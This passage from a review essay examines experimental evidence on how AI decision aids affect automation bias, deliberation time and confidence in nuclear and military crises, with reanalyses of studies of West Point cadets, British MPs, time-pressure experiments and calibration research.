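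The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers under pressure to act fast might defer to a machine. But West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat, so they have a strong motive to learn when the systems fail.

The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aid's advice against the picture:

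| Outcome in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice (automation bias) | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice (algorithm aversion) | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Automation bias when the advice was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they have a different denominator. The raw rates divide the errors by all rounds, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Halving the number of rounds gives 20/258, or 7.8 percent, for the cadets and 143/796, or 18.0 percent, for the public. These are almost the same as the adjusted rates, which come from a regression on 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong. Adjusting for age, sex, AI background, beliefs about AI and practice scores therefore changed very little.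 On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative, because they seem to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice in 229 of them, or 89 percent. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice images correctly, and at that rate they would already have had the right answer in about 200 of the 258 rounds.

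The counts can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, or their conclusion that cadets did so as often as civilians. The researchers do acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they trusted themselves rather than because they distrusted the machine. A better measure would count only the rounds in which the respondent began with the wrong answer and the AI offered the right one.

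### Skill at the task

The public identified only 52 percent of the practice images correctly, compared with the cadets' 77 percent. This matters because people who are good at a task should overrule an adviser more often, even if they think just as highly of the adviser. Let *s* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the adviser is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree about an aircraft, the chance that the adviser is the one who is right is

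*a*(1 − *s*) / (*a*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *a*))

If an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees with someone who is right 77 percent of the time, that person should put the adviser's chance of being right at 41 percent and keep their answer. Someone who is right 52 percent of the time should put it at 68 percent and switch. An average cadet and an average civilian would therefore have behaved differently even if both had judged the AI's accuracy perfectly.

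Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and found no clear link between those scores and automation bias. But five images are a very rough test of skill, since someone who guesses will get at least three right half the time. The adjustment probably removed only part of the difference.

If skill explains much of the cadets' advantage, that advantage may not carry over to a nuclear crisis. Cadets can learn the shape of a wing in a few minutes, but no serving officer has seen the early signs of a real nuclear attack. A warning officer is therefore more like the civilians, who were right 52 percent of the time, than the cadets, who were right 77 percent of the time, and has more reason than the cadets to rely on the machine.

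### How cadets responded to evidence of testing

Cadets also differed from civilians in what made them change their answers:

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| After AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| After advice from an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After advice from an adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

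Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians after every kind of advice, and a little over half as often overall, so the two groups had different baseline rates. Kahn and colleagues give a higher overall rate elsewhere for cadets too, so the comparisons are again more reliable than the rates themselves. Neither group treated the AI and the human adviser very differently, although cadets were far more sceptical of AI when asked. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points.

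Cadets and young civilians differed most clearly in how they reacted to testing. Learning that an adviser had been tested extensively raised the cadets' switching rate by 3.9 points and the young civilians' by 0.3. The difference between these effects is 3.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 6 if every round is treated as independent. The figures combine AI and human advisers, so they don't show that cadets respond more strongly to the testing of AI in particular. Civilians also respond somewhat to testing, which raised switching after AI advice by 1.7 points in Horowitz and Kahn's full sample.

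Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets have learned to trust a system as much as its record justifies. That reading is sensible, because testing is normally a good reason to believe an adviser. Testing was not a good reason in this experiment, because they randomised whether the advice was right, and the tested advisers made as many mistakes as the untested ones.

The same habit could be risky with a nuclear decision aid, because nobody can test one on a real attack. An officer who hears that the aid has passed extensive testing may not ask what the tests left out. On this evidence, claims of extensive testing might sway officers more than civilians.

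### What the West Point comparison leaves open

The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had been widely available for more than two years. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is right, but the second is an assumption that they could check cheaply by giving the survey to a new group of young civilians.

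The cadets and civilians also differ in ways that matching on age and university attendance does not remove. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians, and 59 percent of the cadets studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. If each country contributed equally, only about 78 of the civilians would be American, too few for a precise comparison.

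The study did not randomly assign military training, so it can't show that training made the difference. Cadets chose to apply to West Point and were selected by it, so they may have differed from the other participants before any training. After controlling for group, people with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which is slight evidence against AI education as the explanation. The index of AI background is crude, though, and a linear estimate would miss a relationship that rises and then falls. A better test would teach half of a class about automation bias before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

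Cadets also have less experience than commanders. Their average age was just under 23, and they had not spent years working with systems that are nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, who could be more or less prone to either error. The study also measured only errors of commission. Respondents who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the study can't show whether cadets would overlook a threat that the system had failed to flag.

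Real crews sometimes reject a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, crews also fired on aircraft that were not hostile, but because they trusted incorrect output. Like those shootdowns, the Vincennes case is a single episode without a comparison group.

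### Members of Parliament and an enemy's machine

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran parallel experiments on how British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) react to an adversary's automated launch system in a nuclear scenario. No participants received an AI aid, but the experiments are still useful here because they tested whether a large effect of AI on the public also appeared among MPs.

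In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on. Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to be more believable, because a computer would carry it out even though doing so would be suicidal.

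The surveys covered 800 citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 MPs in October 2024. The table compares the MPs with the first sample of citizens.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would launch if NATO attacked | +12.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental Russian launch | +13 points | +1.6 points |
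| Support for attacking despite the threat | −5 points | −9 points |

The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 percent in both versions, while most of the public thought Russia would probably launch.

The MPs' beliefs also reacted differently from the public's. Their estimates showed no effect of automated control, and this null result is more informative than most from small samples. When Schwartz and Horowitz compared a vague threat with an explicit one under human control, the MPs' estimates rose by only 3.6 points, but the change was statistically significant, so the standard error was probably about 2 points. If the comparison between human and automated control was similarly precise, it would very likely have detected an effect of 12 points.

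Yet automation reduced the MPs' willingness to attack by nine points, compared with five among the public. The 95 percent interval for the MPs' drop runs from roughly 1 to 17 points, so it is compatible with the public's five. Among the public, the effect on willingness was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second, which used milder wording.

Some of the contrast may come from the design. Each citizen read only one of the two explicit threats, but every MP read both, in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz had MPs read both because this gives more precise results with few participants, and they cite research in which the two designs gave similar results. Still, an MP who has just put the chance of a launch at 40 percent may repeat that figure for the second threat to seem consistent. The wording is a less likely explanation, because the second public sample read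 the same milder version as the MPs and still found the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put that effect at over 13 points in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* and call their results "meaningful but modest".

They offer two explanations for why MPs became less willing to attack even though they did not think a launch was more likely. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

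The second explanation could also apply to AI aids. An adviser who privately doubts an aid's warning might still act on it because ignoring a recorded warning would be hard to defend later. If so, the usual measure of influence, how far an official's own estimate moves, would miss some of the aid's effect on decisions. This is speculation, and concern about blame could also make an official refuse to act on an aid's warning.

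### Differences among officials

"Elites" may not respond alike either. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, surveyed British parliamentarians and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. They varied how strongly the public supported nuclear strikes and did not involve AI at all. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes the three scenarios:

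| Scenario | Effect of strong public support |
|---|---|
| First use of nuclear weapons after an Iranian chemical attack | More willingness to endorse a strike |
| Retaliation after a North Korean nuclear strike | Significant effect among British officials, but not among US officials or British parliamentarians |
| Nuclear threats by India against Pakistan | All groups found the threats more credible |

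The North Korean result doesn't establish that British officials are more responsive than American ones. If the effect were 12 points among British officials and 8 points among Americans, each with a margin of error of 10 points, only the British effect would be statistically significant. But the difference between them would be 4 points with a margin of about 14, which is not significant. Similarly, a significant result among the public and an insignificant one among officers don't alone establish that an AI aid influences the public but not officers.

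The study also gives a reason to care how the public reacts to AI warnings even if officials react differently. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, a government might publish an AI system's estimate that an attack is coming, or someone might leak it. If the estimate made citizens more willing to support a strike, officials who distrusted the system could still feel pressure to act. A launch decision that takes minutes would leave no time for this. The evidence for such pressure is also strongest for a nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons, whereas a warning of incoming missiles would usually concern an attack by a nuclear-armed state. Smetana and colleagues found that public opinion influenced officials less once the other side had already used a nuclear weapon.

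## Whether AI advice lengthens or shortens deliberation

Supporters of military AI often say it will save time, but they disagree about what to do with the time saved. Messmer argues that if AI in early-warning and surveillance systems gave leaders longer to decide, it could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023 that AI could speed up commanders' decisions. Software that analyses sensor data faster could have either effect, depending on whether people spend the extra minutes thinking or act sooner.

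### Time available, time used and time spent checking

The time available runs from the first warning to the last moment a leader can still act. The time used ends earlier, when the leader commits to a choice, and only some of it is spent checking whether the warning is right.

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt that faster processing would give leaders more time to think. Even a very accurate system can make a mistake that starts a nuclear war, so officials would have to check its alerts. Checking is slower because AI systems also make errors that no human would make, and their reasoning is often opaque. The extra checking could use up all the time that the software saved.

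Suppose officials have 15 minutes between detecting a possible launch and the last moment to respond. An AI aid cuts the analysis of the sensor data from five minutes to three. The figures are invented:

| Minutes spent on | No aid | Aid with a brief check | Aid with a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the data | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking the result | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Choosing a response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
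| Total before committing | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| Left unused | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The aid saves two minutes of analysis. With the brief check, officials also spend two minutes less on checking and commit with six minutes to spare. With the full check, they spend three extra minutes finding out what the aid's estimate is based on, so they finish a minute later than they would without the aid. In general, an aid shortens deliberation only if it saves more time in analysis than it adds in checking.

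The five minutes of manual analysis may also include checking that the table leaves out, because analysts who work through radar tracks themselves can notice a fault as they go. But if a second sensor can confirm or rule out a launch within seconds, a full check may take little time. Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate how long the checks would take, so their argument is a good reason to measure that time, but it isn't evidence that the aid would waste time.

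### How researchers measure deliberation

The simplest measure is response time, from when the advice appears to when the participant chooses. It includes reading, thinking, checking and hesitating, so an aid that produces a page of text will lengthen response time even if nobody checks the advice.

Slower responses are not necessarily more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by LLM explanations. People took much longer with the most persuasive explanations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Explanations also made people rely on the AI more, and much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

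Researchers can get closer to testing whether AI advice lengthens or shortens deliberation by asking participants for a first decision before showing the advice, then timing the second decision separately. The second timing still includes some reading and hesitation, but not forming a first view.

Another option is to put each piece of evidence behind a button and record what people open after the advice appears. If Burga had done this with the 25 early-warning indicators, the experiment could have shown whether people with a trusted aid stopped reading them. The record would show which evidence people never checked, but not whether they understood what they opened.

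Wargames usually record only the deadline for each move, so they do not measure how long a team deliberates. A team that submits its move after 20 minutes may have decided after five.

### Why the time limit has to vary

An experiment in which everyone has the same time limit can show what an aid does under that limit. It can't show whether time pressure made people rely on the aid, because nobody had more time. Nor is it enough to give everyone the aid and vary the limit, since people may also choose differently in a hurry when they have no advice. Researchers need to randomise both. Suppose they did, and these shares of each group launched a strike:

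| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 15% | 10% |
| AI aid | 45% | 20% |

The aid adds 30 points under the short limit and 10 under the long one, so time pressure increases its effect by

(45 − 15) − (20 − 10) = 20 points

A study with only the short time limit would report the 30-point difference but could not show that more time would have removed most of it. If everyone had the aid, a study would find a 25-point gap between the time limits and attribute all of it to reliance on the aid, although haste alone accounts for five of those points.

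Such a study needs a lot of people, because the result combines the errors of four groups. With *n* people in each, the standard error is

√((0.15 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / *n*) = √(0.625/*n*)

A study would need about 123 people per group, or nearly 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference. Burga's study had 113 in total.

Comparing people who happened to decide quickly with people who happened to decide slowly can't show whether the extra time changed their decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were more likely to reject correct AI advice and to stick to their own correct answers. The extra time may have made them more sceptical, or they may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice.

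### What nuclear and crisis studies recorded

No published nuclear-crisis experiment appears to have randomised both the time limit and the AI aid. Burga gave everyone 105 seconds per crisis, and the German soldiers who analysed news articles all had 30 minutes. In the nine-country aircraft study, the limits of 7 and 10 seconds applied to viewing the picture, not to weighing the advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) compares simulated nuclear crises with and without deadlines, but language models made the decisions.

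The Taiwan blockade workshop offers some reasons to expect an AI adviser to slow a crisis meeting. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that an AI system produces new data as well as sorting old data, and officials have to authenticate and weigh the new data. Other people's use of AI could also cause delay. The experts considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest, which could provoke public demands for a tougher response while officials were still checking whether it was real. They also struggled to interpret Chinese moves when they didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen them.

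A government that delays could lose the initiative, but its officials could also have time to question their assumptions. Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect groups that are short of time to feel strong pressure to go along with the AI, so the same assistant might slow down a long meeting and cut short a hurried one. Their workshop offers a possible explanation of how a delay might arise, but they report no timings from which to estimate its length.

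There is better evidence on how people behave under time pressure in a nuclear emergency, but it involves no AI aid. In 2021 Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put Princeton students and Washington policy professionals through a virtual-reality simulation of a president facing an incoming nuclear strike. In an earlier demonstration, according to a press account quoted by Princeton, volunteers had 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before losing them. A Princeton seminar summary says the project's results cast doubt on whether a president would assess the options rationally.

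Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, also deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards. Other researchers could count the questions participants asked before committing, as a baseline for a later version in which some participants have an AI aid.

### Experiments under time pressure in other fields

The design that nuclear researchers need has been used outside their field. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) randomised both time pressure and AI advice among 316 people recruited online. Participants followed a set of rules to treat imaginary sick aliens based on their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

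All participants worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The countdowns added time pressure, but they could spend more than 60 seconds on an alien. Some participants received the AI's advice with the puzzle, and others only after giving a first answer.

| Advice | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Followed faulty advice |
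|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | |
| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | |
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

The timers shortened deliberation far more than the advice did. People who received advice with the puzzle answered about 10 seconds faster than people with no advice when there were no timers, and about 3 seconds faster when there were, but both differences could be due to chance. With timers, people who received advice after giving a first answer took about 11 seconds longer than people with no advice, with a margin of error of about 10 seconds. Whether advice lengthened deliberation therefore seems to have depended partly on when it arrived.

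Time pressure also raised the share of faulty advice that people followed, by 18 percentage points when the advice came with the puzzle and by 8 points when it came after a first answer. The difference between the two increases is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the experiment doesn't establish that deciding first protects people from time pressure. Making officials commit to a judgement before they see the AI's may also have a drawback. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, 2026) found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but also led people to ignore correct advice more often.

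Hurried participants followed more faulty advice, but this didn't make them much less accurate overall because the AI was usually right. The timers reduced accuracy by 15 points for unaided people and by only 3 for people who saw the advice with the puzzle. Relying on the AI made sense under time pressure on a stream of routine puzzles, but a nuclear warning officer can't make up for one catastrophic error by being right the rest of the time.

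An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues showed 159 people timers in some five-minute blocks and not in others. After working with a timer, people kept up the faster pace in later blocks without one. Researchers who test the same people with and without a deadline may therefore underestimate its effect. Crews who always train under time pressure might also hurry when a crisis leaves them hours to decide, though nobody seems to have tested this.

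### Needing the advice more, or trusting it more

People under time pressure may follow an aid more often simply because their own judgement is worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of face photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a facial-recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 17.7 percent of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8 percent after a 10-second view.

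But a shorter look also made people's first answers worse, which gave the system more mistakes to correct. The reported averages imply that first answers were wrong about 37 percent of the time after 2 seconds and 32 percent after 10, so people disagreed with the system in roughly those shares of trials. If nearly all their changes were towards the system's answer, they switched to it in about 48 percent of disagreements after 2 seconds and 46 percent after 10. With less time, people therefore seem to have needed the system more without becoming much more deferential to it.

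Hua and colleagues also found that people did not accept the system's errors significantly more often under time pressure. Each person saw only two errors per time limit, though, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. It also limited how long people saw the faces, not how long they took to answer. These conditions are similar to those of a warning officer whose sensor track disappears, but not to those of a president with ten minutes left to weigh an estimate.

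Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI aid. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the aid) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

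Part of that measured reliance may be random variation in people's estimates. Someone who estimates 40 percent one day and 45 percent two weeks later, while ignoring an aid that displays 60, gets a reliance score of 5/(15 + 5) = 0.25. If the countdown made people's estimates more erratic, it could have raised the score without making anyone trust the aid more. A group that estimated twice without the aid would have shown how much of the score was noise.

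The aid turned a correct judgement about a clinical threshold into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Those errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. More experienced staff relied on the aid less. This is mildly encouraging for nuclear officers, but pathologists have seen thousands of real tumours, and nuclear officers have no comparable experience of real nuclear crises.

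People can also rely less on an aid when they have less time. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which shortening the time for a first judgement had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time to reconsider usually reduced it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, cites work in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's.

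This makes sense if changing one's mind takes effort. People can then save time by adopting the machine's estimate if they have no view yet, or by keeping their own view if they do. A leader who first hears about a possible attack from an AI aid might defer to it under pressure, while one who already believes that missiles are coming might not have time to take in a correct AI report that the alarm is false. A nuclear experiment should therefore vary both when the advice arrives and how long people have to decide.

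### Reports of faster targeting

Claims about real military systems are harder to interpret. Accounts of Maven, a US military system that uses AI to help find and process targets, often credit it with much faster targeting. Suppose a team goes from approving 20 targets an hour to 60. The average time per target falls from three minutes to one, but the two minutes saved could have been spent copying coordinates between screens or looking for civilians. Telling which would require a record of what people did with each target before and after the system was introduced.

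The best-known report of hurried checking concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Amoroso and colleagues quote an anonymous source who told the magazines +972 and Local Call that personnel normally spent about 20 seconds checking only that each target was male before authorising a bombing. The Israeli military disputed the magazines' account and said its rules require analysts to examine targets independently.

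If the source is right, the check could hardly have caught the most obvious error, marking the wrong man. But the figure is one person's estimate, not a timed record. It also doesn't show how long people spent on each target before the system was introduced, so it can't establish how much the AI shortened that time.

People may have hurried because of pressure from their superiors rather than because of the software. Another anonymous source told the magazines that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this pressure, which commanders create, from the pressure in nuclear early warning, where the missile's flight time sets the limit. But many nuclear crises would last for days, and officials who receive a new AI estimate every few minutes could come under pressure to respond at the same pace, even with no missile in the air.

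## What AI advice does to confidence

Two leaders can get the same AI advice and make the same decision but differ in how sure they are of that decision. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 65 percent may keep looking for signs of a false alarm, while one who puts it at 95 percent may stop.

Calabria (2026) argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that AI will make nuclear decision-makers overconfident, for example about how vulnerable an enemy's forces are to a first strike. In *Military AI*, Oktenli imagines an operator who sees a recommendation to attack with "87 percent" beside it, and argues that people in this position often defer to the number. A rival view is that displaying an aid's uncertainty makes people more cautious, because people who see a figure of 55 percent will realize that the aid could easily be wrong. No published experiment appears to have varied the displayed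 figure in a simulated nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

### Confidence in the aid, in oneself and in the decision

Suppose an officer looks at radar data and is 60 percent sure that they show an attack. That is the officer's confidence in their own judgement, or self-confidence. An AI aid then identifies the objects as debris, and the officer believes that such an aid is right 80 percent of the time, which is confidence in the aid. If the aid is equally accurate for attacks and debris, and its errors are independent of the officer's, the officer should now put the chance of an attack at

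(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27 percent

The officer should therefore be about 73 percent confident in a final decision to treat the objects as debris. An officer who is 95 percent sure has become overconfident in the decision, even if both earlier figures were reasonable.

Studies often measure either confidence in the technology or confidence in the decision, but not both. Lushenko's war college ratings, for example, measure officers' confidence in the technology but not how sure they would be of a decision they made with it.

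### Scoring an estimate

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events to which they give a 70 percent chance will happen. Researchers often score estimates with the Brier score:

Brier score = (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If no attack comes, an estimate of 67 percent scores 0.67² ≈ 0.45 and one of 20 percent scores 0.04. If an attack does come, the same estimates score 0.11 and 0.64. Because a single score can reflect luck, researchers average many scores.

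The score gives people no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of an event is *q*, an estimate of *p* scores on average

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. But the average says little about warnings of very rare events. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a device that always displays 0 percent averages 0.0001, which is almost perfect, and never warns anyone.

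In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested nearly 1,900 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, none of whom had an AI aid. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and they would have scored 0.250 by answering 50 percent every time.

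When the officials were 90 percent sure that a statement was true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. Those estimates would have scored about 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² ≈ 0.35 on average, whereas an estimate of 57 percent would have scored about 0.25. Statements the officials thought more likely were in fact true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of what they knew.

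The officials also tended to believe whatever a question proposed. Friedman randomly gave them one of two opposite versions of a question, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to 110. An aid that displays only the chance of an attack might encourage the same error. Also displaying the chances of a sensor fault or a satellite launch might reduce it, but nobody seems to have tested either possibility with nuclear warnings.

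Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but still worse than answering 50 percent every time. Officials would presumably try harder in a crisis than on a survey. Even so, the people using AI aids would probably already be overconfident, and an aid with well-calibrated estimates could make some of them less so.

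### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Nuclear attacks are probably much rarer than the one event in a thousand assumed in an earlier example. Suppose the chance of an attack before an alarm is 1 in 10,000. The alarm catches 99 percent of attacks and sounds falsely in one harmless case in 1,000. When it sounds, the chance of an attack is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 percent

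There are about ten false alarms for every real one, so about 9 percent of alarms are real. The earlier example gave the same percentage because its false-alarm rate and its rate of attacks were both ten times higher.

An accurate display of "99 percent", meaning the share of attacks the system catches, could therefore mislead a leader. A leader who mistook that figure for the chance of an attack would raise their estimate from well below the 61 percent launch threshold in Burga's experiment to well above it.

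The chance that an alarm signals a real attack also depends on what was happening before it. In a crisis so severe that the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the same alarm raises that chance to 91 percent. Nobody has the data to say which prior is correct, so an aid that displays a precise chance of attack is relying on a guess. Displaying the result for several priors would make this clear, but it would also give a hurried leader more to read.

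Counting the same evidence twice can also create false certainty. If an independent sensor of a different kind raises a second alarm of the same quality, the chance of an attack rises from 9 to 99 percent. An AI summary of the first sensor's data adds no independent evidence, so a leader who treats it as a second alarm will be 99 percent sure of an attack when the chance is still 9 percent.

### Misplaced certainty in a cyber-nuclear wargame

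*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider and colleagues, 2023) offers the best experimental evidence on certainty in a simulated nuclear crisis, though it tested cyber weapons and vulnerabilities, not AI aids. The 580 players formed 115 teams, usually of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally powerful rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the rival invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

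The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons. They told others that the rival had such a weapon against them. The rest got both the weapon and the warning, or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
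| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The difference in alerts between teams with and without the cyber weapon is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so it could be chance. The result for nuclear use is stronger. Nine of the 97 teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons, and all nine had the cyber weapon. The percentages imply that about 55 teams had it. If the cyber weapon made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that group is less than 1 percent.

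In the game, teams vulnerable to a cyberattack mostly held back, and several players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Many theorists had instead expected fear of a cyberattack to push states into striking early, before they lost control of their weapons. But some vulnerable teams, fearing that a cyberattack would disarm them, took the dangerous step of letting lower-level commanders launch or planning to automate the launch.

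Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced certainty about the cyber weapon may be the greater danger. The handouts described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same words, including how long the effect would last ("an undetermined amount of time"). Players still tended to treat their own weapon as dependable and play down the threat to themselves. In the second scenario, more than 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans.

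It is harder to show that this certainty was misplaced. The handout said the weapon had a high probability of success, so a team that relied on it was partly believing its briefing. The researchers did not ask players how likely the weapon was to work, and they did not decide in advance whether it would, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The weapon also gave teams a new option, which could have made them bolder even if they judged its chances accurately.

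An AI aid that estimated a high chance of destroying an enemy's missiles might embolden a leader in a similar way, as Calabria fears. The game makes that more plausible, but it is only indirect evidence. Even on cyber weapons, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* calls current understanding "inchoate at best and misguided at worst".

### Confidence in military experiments

Military experiments with AI aids have mostly recorded decisions, which are only indirect evidence of confidence. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that AI labels did not affect Australians' decisions to shoot. They limit this finding to fairly simple situations, in which people feel confident in what they can see for themselves.

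Descriptions of testing swayed the cadets that Kahn and colleagues studied, but those descriptions did not express confidence about a particular aircraft. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has proposed studying how analysts in high-stakes work use the uncertainty that AI systems express, because its effect on their trust and reliance remains unclear.

### Whether an aid's confidence spreads to its users

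Civilian experiments have measured confidence more directly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 Americans to predict from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 alone again. They always gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its stated confidence averaged about 80 percent. Without it, participants were right about 64 percent of the time.

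Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's during the second round. In the third round, without the AI, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than at the start, but their accuracy had not improved. Before working with the AI, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, but afterwards this link disappeared.

When the AI acted as an adviser, participants' average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final decisions. This convergence can be reasonable, because someone who adopts the answer of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time should be about 80 percent sure of it. The change in self-confidence is more worrying, because it carried over to predictions that the AI had not helped with.

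The AI's effect on calibration depended on how confident participants were at the start. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence level made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its level improved their calibration. A less confident AI might have helped more people.

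When the AI was an adviser, participants whose confidence was less well calibrated adopted its answers less often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Li and colleagues think the AI had made these people surer of themselves, and so more willing to overrule it. Working daily with a confident aid could therefore make an officer more likely to dismiss its correct warnings.

Telling participants after each prediction whether they were right weakened the effect. With this feedback, their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the third round than in the first.

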